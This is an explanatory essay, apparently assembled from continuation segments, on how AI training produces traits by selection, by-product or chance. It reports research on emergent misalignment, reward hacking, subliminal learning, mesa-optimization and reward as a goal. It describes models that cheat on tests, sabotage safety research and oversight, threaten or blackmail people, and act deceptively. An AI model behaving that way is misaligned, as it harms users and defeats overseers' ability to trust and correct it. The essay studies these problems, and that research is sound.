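Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. We would expect this if training raised the model's raw score for "goblin" through weights used in both settings. Adding 1 to the raw score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether that probability was one in 1,000 or one in 80,000. So the goblins in ordinary answers were probably a by-product of the goblins in Nerdy ones.

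OpenAI then unknowingly trained on outputs containing this by-product. Developers often reuse a model's rollouts as fine-tuning examples, and GPT-5.5's examples mentioned many goblins and gremlins, along with unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Imitating these examples lowered the loss, so training now selected directly for a habit that had first spread without being selected for.

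### From insecure code to threats

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a trait far more elaborate than a verbal tic could spread from a narrow task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security holes the user wasn't warned about. The resulting model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

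Training on bad advice has the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 30 times per question. Another model judged 17% to 35% of the 240 answers to be misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After fine-tuning on good answers about the same subjects, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

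These percentages are rough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that it doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. But neither problem would easily explain such a large gap between models that the same judge scored in the same way.

In a control experiment where the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write it but doesn't become broadly misaligned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) explains this by treating each training example as evidence about the character who is answering. Someone who secretly adds security flaws to a stranger's code is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is only following instructions.

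Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a malicious character answers this way / chance that an honest one does)

Suppose the odds that the character is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious character leaves a security hole in 50% of its answers while an honest character does so in 5%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by ten, so they are even after three answers and 1,000 to 1 in favor of malice after six. If the user asked for the hole, both characters would supply it, and the odds wouldn't change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example makes it less surprising that a few thousand answers about code can change how a model answers everything else.

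The same reasoning applies to stranger results. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

### Characters that the model already knew

None of the 6,000 programming answers shows how a megalomaniac talks about ruling the world. The model must have learned that earlier, from its pretraining text, which contains many villains. Predicting a villain's lines lowers the pretraining loss, so pretraining selected for that ability.

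In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for traces of these characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activity from pretraining text, then compared the features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity.

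The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less about how to behave than a full written answer. The model became misaligned anyway, which suggests that most of what produced the misalignment was already in the model. Some of these models described themselves in their chains of thought as having a "bad boy persona".

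The change can be small and easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a rank-1 change to one weight matrix was enough to cause emergent misalignment. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. If the misaligned behavior were a new structure with many parts, we would expect it to take longer to build and to remove.

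Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the features to their source by searching a million web documents for text that activated them. They found many stories about villains and domination. But the web documents were a substitute for the models' real pretraining data, which is secret, and text that activates a feature isn't necessarily the text that created it. Fine-tuning on the documents they found didn't reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. That fits the idea of a character, since an answer the assistant itself gives is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a story about a villain.

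Steering results could also be misleading if adding almost any feature made a model behave badly. To check this, Vetter and colleagues steered with features chosen at random from those that had changed most. These produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2–5% for the features they had picked for their meaning. The most effective single feature reached 62%, compared with 35% for fine-tuning.

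### Cheating and what it implies

Reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing the intended task, can have similar effects. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny reproduced this kind of spread with a Llama model in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and it rose when the cheating started.

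Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it was about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. The reward was the same, so it can't explain the misalignment by itself. Another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested, so the method may not work for every model.

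Teaching the model the same idea in advance also failed. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. When they questioned the model, it approved of cheating, even under pressure. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character instead of replacing it.

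How far a trait spreads also varies. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it gave no misaligned answers on their main test.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and instead examines how similar the model's internal activity is on the training examples and the test questions. The disagreement is partly about the level of explanation, since a model could represent an insecure program and a threat similarly because both suggest a malicious author.

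### Preferences hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, the training examples are visibly bad. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can also spread through data that has no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favorite animal more often.

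They also proved a theorem about why it happens, which is easiest to follow for squared error. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and a small training step moves the teacher's weights by d. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight, on whatever inputs the student will train on. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of imitation with learning rate η moves the student's weights by

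ηJᵀJd

To see how far this goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step can't move the student away from the teacher. If the teacher's step lowered the loss on some trait by following the gradient of that loss, the student's step also lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, even if the student's training inputs have nothing to do with the trait.

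Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is a, and its score for some number is a + b. Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls raises a to 0.1, and therefore its number score to 0.1. A second copy, the student, learns to match only that number score. The gradient pushes a and b equally, so both rise to 0.05, and the student gains half of the teacher's liking for owls.

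A student with different starting weights might connect owls and numbers differently. If its number score were b − a, matching the teacher would raise b to 0.05 and lower a to −0.05, so its preference for owls would weaken. Across many such accidental connections, the effects would tend to cancel. This is why the theorem requires the two models to start from the same weights, or from weights so similar that J is almost the same.

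The theorem covers only one small step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student toward the teacher, particularly if the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned from real digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started with the same initial weights and learned to imitate only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise.

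The student recognized 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on about 78% of the steps, and these small effects added up. When the researchers removed the shared part of the gradient at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student imitated the meaningless outputs as well as before.

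### How much must the two models share?

Much of this transfer appears to happen through one direction in a model's internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) replaced the teacher's instruction to love an animal with a single vector added to its activity. Students still picked up the preference, and they had learned a similar vector of their own. In one model, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't transfer, and adding the corresponding vectors directly had no effect either. Training on the numbers can apparently activate a preference only if the model already has a suitable direction for it.

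Blank and colleagues explained that transfer between different models usually fails because models represent the same concept with different directions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires shared starting weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer still occurred without them, though it was weaker. They used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, and many training settings. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain in those students' probability of naming it.

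| What teacher and student share | Pythia: share of students | Pythia: median gain (points) | OLMo: share of students | OLMo: median gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Pythia models with different "pretraining data" saw the same texts in a different order, while OLMo models with different "pretraining data" saw different collections of texts. Sharing starting weights clearly helped transfer in Pythia but not in OLMo, where sharing the texts seems to have mattered slightly more. The theorem therefore describes a sufficient condition for transfer, but in real models traits can also transfer in other ways.

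One way a trait can pass from teacher to student is through how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40–92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo only 5–36% did.

A teacher isn't necessary. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with uniformly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a model toward a chosen animal. They then left some of the other numbers out of the loss, which changed the animal the model named as its favorite. The numbers that worked best differed between models trained by the same recipe with different seeds. A link between a number and elephants is therefore partly an accident of the training run, and later training can turn it into a preference users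 would notice.

Subliminal learning can pass on more than simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned from 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a random network with 420 weights. A student model then trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The random network was arbitrary, so pretraining can't have taught the student to predict it.

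Rewards can also pass traits from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, which a judge model scored, and it still picked up the judge's hidden trait. Developers who use one model to grade another could therefore pass on the grader's traits without copying any of its text.

### From one model generation to the next

Developers train new models on text from older ones, so a trait could persist long after its original cause is gone. Goblin mentions passed from rewarded rollouts into fine-tuning data, which OpenAI calls a feedback loop. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. However, its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may have contributed along with the inherited text.

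Copying alone doesn't push a trait to become more or less common in such a loop. Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples contain a tic, and the next model imitates them perfectly. If the developers draw 10,000 new examples from that model, about 100 will contain the tic, give or take ten, a random change called drift. The tic becomes steadily more common only if something favors it, such as a reward or employees who choose the liveliest answers as examples.

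A ratchet would also need something that made the habit hard to remove, and nothing in the model seems to depend on goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, it relied on an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

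Broader traits can be harder to filter out. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* investigates what its researchers call hereditary traits of Gemini models, including doubting that the year is really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data. Both traits appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but largely disappeared when the same prompts were paired with their original answers, which came from other companies' models.

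About 7% of the prompts led to answers that mentioned dates. The student doubted the date when only these prompts had Gemini's answers, but not when only these prompts had the other models' answers. Yet deleting these prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail and the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. They suggest that when the obvious examples are missing, the student learns the trait from related behavior in the remaining answers. Rosser and Lee also found that filtering often had little effect on OLMo's habits, including its use of bold text and its tendency to tell users that their feelings are valid.

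Google DeepMind's researchers consider the result evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models had different starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since some transfer can occur even when starting weights differ. But a third Gemini trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so students don't pick up all of their teachers' traits.

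These traits are easier to replace than to delete, so developers can reverse them if they have a teacher without the trait. A company that always uses its own previous model as the teacher might not have one. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* predicts that developers will be able to correct narrow, noticeable behaviors fairly easily by training against them, but that abstract attitudes could be much harder to change quickly. It also points out that other companies write software that relies on how current models behave. An accidental habit could therefore become hard to remove because programs outside the model depend on it. No one has followed a trait through several generations to see whether gains outnumber losses, and Google DeepMind's experiments cover only one step from teacher to student.

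### Were these traits selected for after all?

Someone who thinks training selects for such dispositions can reply that it rewarded the villain persona at two stages. Pretraining rewarded models for predicting villains, and fine-tuning on insecure code rewarded the persona again because a malicious character is more likely to write such code. Wang and colleagues agree with the second point. They propose that these personas make the narrow misbehavior more probable, which lowers the fine-tuning loss.

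*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports this reply. Nadaf blocked a small set of internal "persona" directions throughout fine-tuning, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. But blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which suggests that it was using the persona to do its task. Nadaf tested only one model, and found the directions in a version of it that had already been trained further after pretraining, so they may not come from pretraining alone.

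Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways a model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They varied the learning schedule but found no convincing example of a run that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. Such solutions may still exist, but ordinary training apparently doesn't find them easily.

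The reply is largely right about the mechanism. Pretraining selected for the ability to portray a villain, and fine-tuning probably selected for using that ability. But it doesn't follow that anything selected for the threats, which are a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. The fine-tuning loss covered only answers about code, so two models that write the same insecure code have the same loss even if only one of them threatens people. Pretraining favored threatening language in a villain's dialogue, not in an assistant's answers to ordinary questions.

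The reply is harder to defend for the digit experiment. Removing the part of the gradient that taught digit recognition didn't make the student any worse at its own task, so the student's training can't have selected for that skill. But the teacher had learned the skill from real digits, with an objective that rewarded it, so it didn't arise by accident either. The student's objective alone can't explain why the student recognizes digits.

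## How can one tell whether a disposition was selected for?

Kitkana and Arora could separate digit recognition from the student's own task because they controlled every step of its training. For a finished chatbot, researchers usually have to infer a trait's origin from less direct tests, such as repeating the training with another seed, removing the trait, examining saved copies of the model, or changing the reward or the data.

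### Train again with another seed

If a disposition arose by chance, models trained on the same data with different random seeds should often lack it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a version of this test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

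On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst copies apparently used a shortcut, treating a sentence as implying anything made of its words, which barely lowered their scores on the standard test.

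D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. They distinguish underspecification from failures that the data make likely in every run. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Using the ink improved its score, so other runs should learn to use it too. If the data leave the choice open, different runs should fail in different ways. They varied random seeds and other arbitrary choices in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and found such differences in all of them.

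Newer studies repeat the pretraining of language models, and how similar the runs appear depends on the level of detail compared. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was generally similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that on questions with four options, two runs chose the same answer about 62% of the time.

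Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed the same models through training. The runs became more alike while they learned how common each word is, then less alike once they began to use context, even though the loss kept falling. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest models never did. By the end, the runs agreed well on common words, but their predictions for rare words differed more than before training. This makes sense if the loss largely determines the predictions for common words and leaves more to chance for rare ones.

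The same contrast appears elsewhere. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average scores varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds, but the effect of a training method on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) measured grammar learning under more than 3,000 conditions and found a median gap of only 0.02 between the best and worst of three seeds, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which harmful requests a model refuses depends more on the pretraining run than on the data, and can differ even when a run is repeated with the same seed.

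### Too few runs, too few questions

Three training runs with different seeds are often too few. If chance gives a trait to half of all runs, three runs will all have it or all lack it 25% of the time. Jose and Stastny treat each training run, rather than each test answer, as one observation. With four or five runs per condition, the lowest p-value they could get was 0.008. With three per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1.

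Some of the apparent variation between training runs also comes from the limited number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

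### What seeds can't show

Real variation between training runs doesn't prove drift, because the training objective may allow several solutions. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The training questions fitted both a grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a cruder rule based on word order. For "the unicorn that can sing does move", the grammatical rule gives "does the unicorn that can sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary would put "can" at the front. In one setting, most six-layer models followed the grammatical rule every time, but some never did.

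Both rules predict the training questions, so training selected for having one or the other. The loss explains why a model has a rule at all, and chance helps explain why two models have different ones. The same may be true of the copies of BERT. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues that copies that used syntax lie in a separate region of low loss from copies that relied on shared words. Weights that drifted freely within a single flat region of low loss wouldn't separate this way. With enough seeds, researchers can check whether the models form tight clusters, which suggest distinct solutions, or spread out smoothly, which fits drift better.

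Agreement between training runs doesn't prove selection either. A by-product will appear in every run if the trait that causes it does, just as every beating heart makes a thumping sound. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal structure of a small model during training and found the same overall shape with four different seeds, including a part called the "spacing fin". The fin is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but this doesn't show whether it lowers the loss. A network's design can also give every run the same unselected trait, such as the color information that survives in networks with random weights.

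### Remove the trait and score the model again

To test whether a trait helps, researchers can edit it out of the model's answers, for example by replacing each "goblin" with a more ordinary word, or switch off the weights that produce it. They then recalculate the loss or reward used in training, rather than a benchmark score.

If removing the trait makes the score worse, the trait is useful now, but it may have arisen by chance, as the contact between proteins A and B did. If removing it changes nothing, it may still have helped earlier, as class-selective neurons seem to have done in image classifiers. Darwin wrote, in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, that almost every part of each living thing had probably served other purposes in earlier species. To learn why a trait spread, researchers can remove it from copies of the model saved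 while it was spreading.

### Follow the trait through training

Biologists seldom have the ancestors they need, so Finnigan and colleagues had to reconstruct ancient proteins to explain the fungal proton pump. *Making the right connections*, a paper on the evolution of biological networks, calls such reconstruction delicate and recommends systems whose ancestors scientists can observe directly, such as microbes evolving in a laboratory. A training run is such a system if someone saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at different times), as in the PolyPythias runs, which have 154 checkpoints each.

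Using these checkpoints, van der Wal and colleagues found that a preference for male words arose suddenly between steps 100 and 1,000, while the models were learning grammatical gender. The preference might be a by-product of that learning, or it might have lowered the loss directly if male words were more common in the training text. Researchers could test which explanation is right by reducing the preference in a checkpoint from that period and recalculating the loss.

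*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine seeds of one small model through all 154 checkpoints to see whether the attention heads that seem to help with ambiguous words arise at similar times in training and in similar places in the model.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to replay part of a run. They could take a checkpoint from before the trait appeared and continue its training ten times, each time with the data in a new order. If the trait appeared in all ten runs, the order of the later data probably didn't matter, though the starting weights or the earlier data still might have. Replaying from earlier and later checkpoints would show when the outcome became settled.

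### Retrain without the suspected cause

Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes rejects true facts. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that he didn't. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this to about 250 fine-tuning examples that correct questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. They trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples about real inventions, and both changes made the mistake less common.

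The 250 examples taught the model to reject false inventions, and its mistake of rejecting true ones was probably a by-product. Removing the examples would weaken both habits, so the experiment identified the cause of the mistake but doesn't by itself show that training selected for it.

Another habit of Tülu 3 looks similar but has a different origin. In one set of math problems in its fine-tuning data, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other math sets. In that same set, 65% of the answers used SymPy, a Python library. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other math problems, the model used SymPy 50% more often. It couldn't run the code, so it made up results that were often wrong. Imitating the examples lowered the loss, so training probably selected for using SymPy after LaTeX, although no one intended it. The habit persisted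 through later reinforcement learning on math, even though wrong answers earned no reward.

Retraining is more convincing when researchers vary the suspected cause in both directions and include a control. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) did this for GPT-2's preference between two ways of phrasing a sentence. On average, strengthening the relevant pattern in the fine-tuning data raised the measure of preference by 0.73, while weakening the pattern lowered it by 0.43 and reversing the pattern lowered it by 0.29. In the control, the measure rose by only 0.03. Each effect had the same direction in all five seeds.

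Researchers can also swap the fine-tuning data of two models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two pretrained models, using three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the fine-tuning data. But each pretrained model came from a single run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from random variation in that run.

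The table shows what each test should find if a trait has only one origin. Mixed origins will give mixed results.

| Origin | New seeds | Removing the trait while it spreads | Retraining without the suspected cause | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for | Usually recurs, unless other solutions work as well | Score gets worse | Weakens or disappears | Spreads while it improves the score |
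| By-product | Recurs if the trait that causes it does | Score stays the same | Disappears along with the trait that causes it | Rises with the trait that causes it |
| Hitchhiker | Seldom recurs | Score stays the same | Disappears, but new samples alone have the same effect | Jumps after a few lucky successes |
| Drift | Varies | Score stays the same | Varies about as much as before | Wanders |

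### Should chance be the default explanation?

These tests take a lot of resources, so it matters what people assume before running them. Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, argues that biologists should start by asking how a feature evolved rather than what it is for. Their null hypothesis should be that the feature survived by chance because it did too little harm for selection to remove it. Palazzo and Kejiou likewise say that anyone who attributes a trait to adaptation must show that drift and biased mutation couldn't have produced it on their own. This idea is older than the neutral theory. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* recounts that the biologist George Williams wrote in 1966 that adaptation was a "special and onerous concept" to use only where necessary.

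An untested appeal to chance is no better than an untested story about usefulness. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, who favor neutral explanations, admit that most of their proposed examples are still speculative. A test may also fail to reject chance only because it is too weak. For example, a comparison of three seeds per condition that requires a p-value below 0.05 can easily miss a real effect of selection.

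The default also suits neural networks less well than genomes, because weights drift less freely than genes. Even if researchers rule out chance, they haven't shown selection for the trait, because by-products also recur across runs. For an elaborate disposition in a language model, a by-product is usually a more plausible alternative to selection than drift is. So it seems better to drop the default but keep Koonin's demand for a comparison with what would have happened without selection for the trait.

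### A neutral baseline for a training run

Biologists have begun to quantify such comparisons. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* predicts the effects of mutations assuming that the demands on each protein never change. Even under this assumption, some mutations are beneficial, for instance because they reverse earlier slight damage. Such beneficial mutations account for a substantial part of the apparent positive selection in mammals, but not all of it. Similarly, a training step that lowers the loss may only be undoing damage from noise.

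One control for reinforcement learning is to train with random rewards, which shows what chance and the algorithm's own biases can produce. But random rewards also remove selection for useful traits, so this control misses dispositions that arise as by-products of those traits. A better control would keep the ordinary reward but prevent the disposition itself from affecting it.

Suppose developers want to know why their chatbot apologizes so much. They could retrain it, using a program to delete the apologies from each rollout before scoring. The model would still write apologies, and training would still reinforce or discourage them along with the rest of the rollout, but the apologies could no longer affect the score. In the equation for gradients, this removes the trait's own effect and leaves the effects of other traits and the noise.

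Suppose 5% of answers contain an apology before training. Across many seeds, the typical figure is 20% after training with the blinded reward and 50% after ordinary training. In log-odds, which the floor at zero distorts less than it does percentages, these are about −2.9, −1.4 and 0, so roughly half of the increase happens without selection for apologies. That half is an estimate of the by-product, and the spread between seeds shows how much chance can add. When training by imitation, developers could instead leave the apologies out of the loss.

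This works for apologies because a program can find and delete them. It would be much harder to delete a tendency to mislead people from an answer without changing the rest. Cost also limits the method. According to *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), researchers who compare pretraining methods seldom repeat runs with several seeds, and two recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion weights used a single run per method. Blinded training is most practical for fine-tuning and short reinforcement learning runs, which are much cheaper to repeat.

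## Can a model's goals be read off its training objective?

Blinded training is hard to apply to a model's goals because no program can delete them from its answers. Here, a model has a goal if it tends to choose whatever actions it expects to bring about a certain result, even in new situations. Many goals can lead to the same behavior during training, so we can't tell from that behavior alone which goal a model has, or whether it has one. People therefore often argue from the training objective, but they disagree about what it implies.

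### Why training might favor a model that searches

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. People designed bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't optimize for anything. In the paper's terms, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective.

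Training might produce such a network if it favors compact solutions, because search can be compact. Suppose the only training task is to find the way through one very long maze. A network could store every turn, but a general method for finding paths might take less space. A network that learned the general method could also solve mazes it had never seen.

Varied tasks could have the same effect. Suppose there are N tasks, each needing its own strategy, and training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the set of possible strategies in half. Teaching the network to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the tasks. Each task then gets

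(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Let P be 100,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 10 tasks, the best value of x is 0.5, so nearly all the work goes into ready-made rules. With 1,000 tasks, the best value is 50, and search supplies 40% of the 125 bits that each task gets. With 2,000 tasks, it is best to spend the whole of training on learning to search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why they expect search to matter more as tasks become more diverse.

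A network that searches for ways to meet an objective could have a different objective from the one it was trained on. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, when every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only when they meet a door that isn't red or a red object that isn't a door.

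Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules are enough for a game like tic-tac-toe. Search takes time, so limits on computation favor ready-made rules. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may not reach a search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

Reasoning models now try out ideas in their chains of thought, which is a kind of search. The goal of this search usually comes from the user's request, so it doesn't show that the models' weights contain a fixed objective.

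Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, doubt that a network would keep its goal separate from the machinery for achieving it. Such a design must store information that would matter only for other goals, so they expect training to favor more specialized solutions. They also argue that an internal objective may be a poor guide to behavior. In their example, a language model proposes plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the plan that seems least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. Given enough proposals, this system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery.

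The hospital example shows that a system can contain an objective without pursuing it cleverly. But the classifier in the example only recognizes features of past lawsuits, so the example is less reassuring about a system that understands the consequences of its plans.

### Reward strengthens behavior but needn't become the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't make reward a model's goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

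A policy gradient update strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. When the robot does this, its network is processing information about trash and bins, so the update strengthens its responses to them. The update can't strengthen reasoning about how to get the button pressed unless the network was already using such reasoning to choose its actions.

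Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for spreading genes but didn't produce animals that have this as their goal. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it, as redness did in the door example. Some textbook proofs show that an agent will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that it explores far more than any agent could in the real world, where trying every possible action would soon destroy it.

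Turner limits the argument to the policy gradient and similar methods, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also hadn't analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about reward and about AIs that pursue it. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader would like, and this raises its score, training will strengthen that reasoning. A model could therefore come to seek reward, but training it with rewards isn't enough to show that it does.

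### Different motives, same behavior

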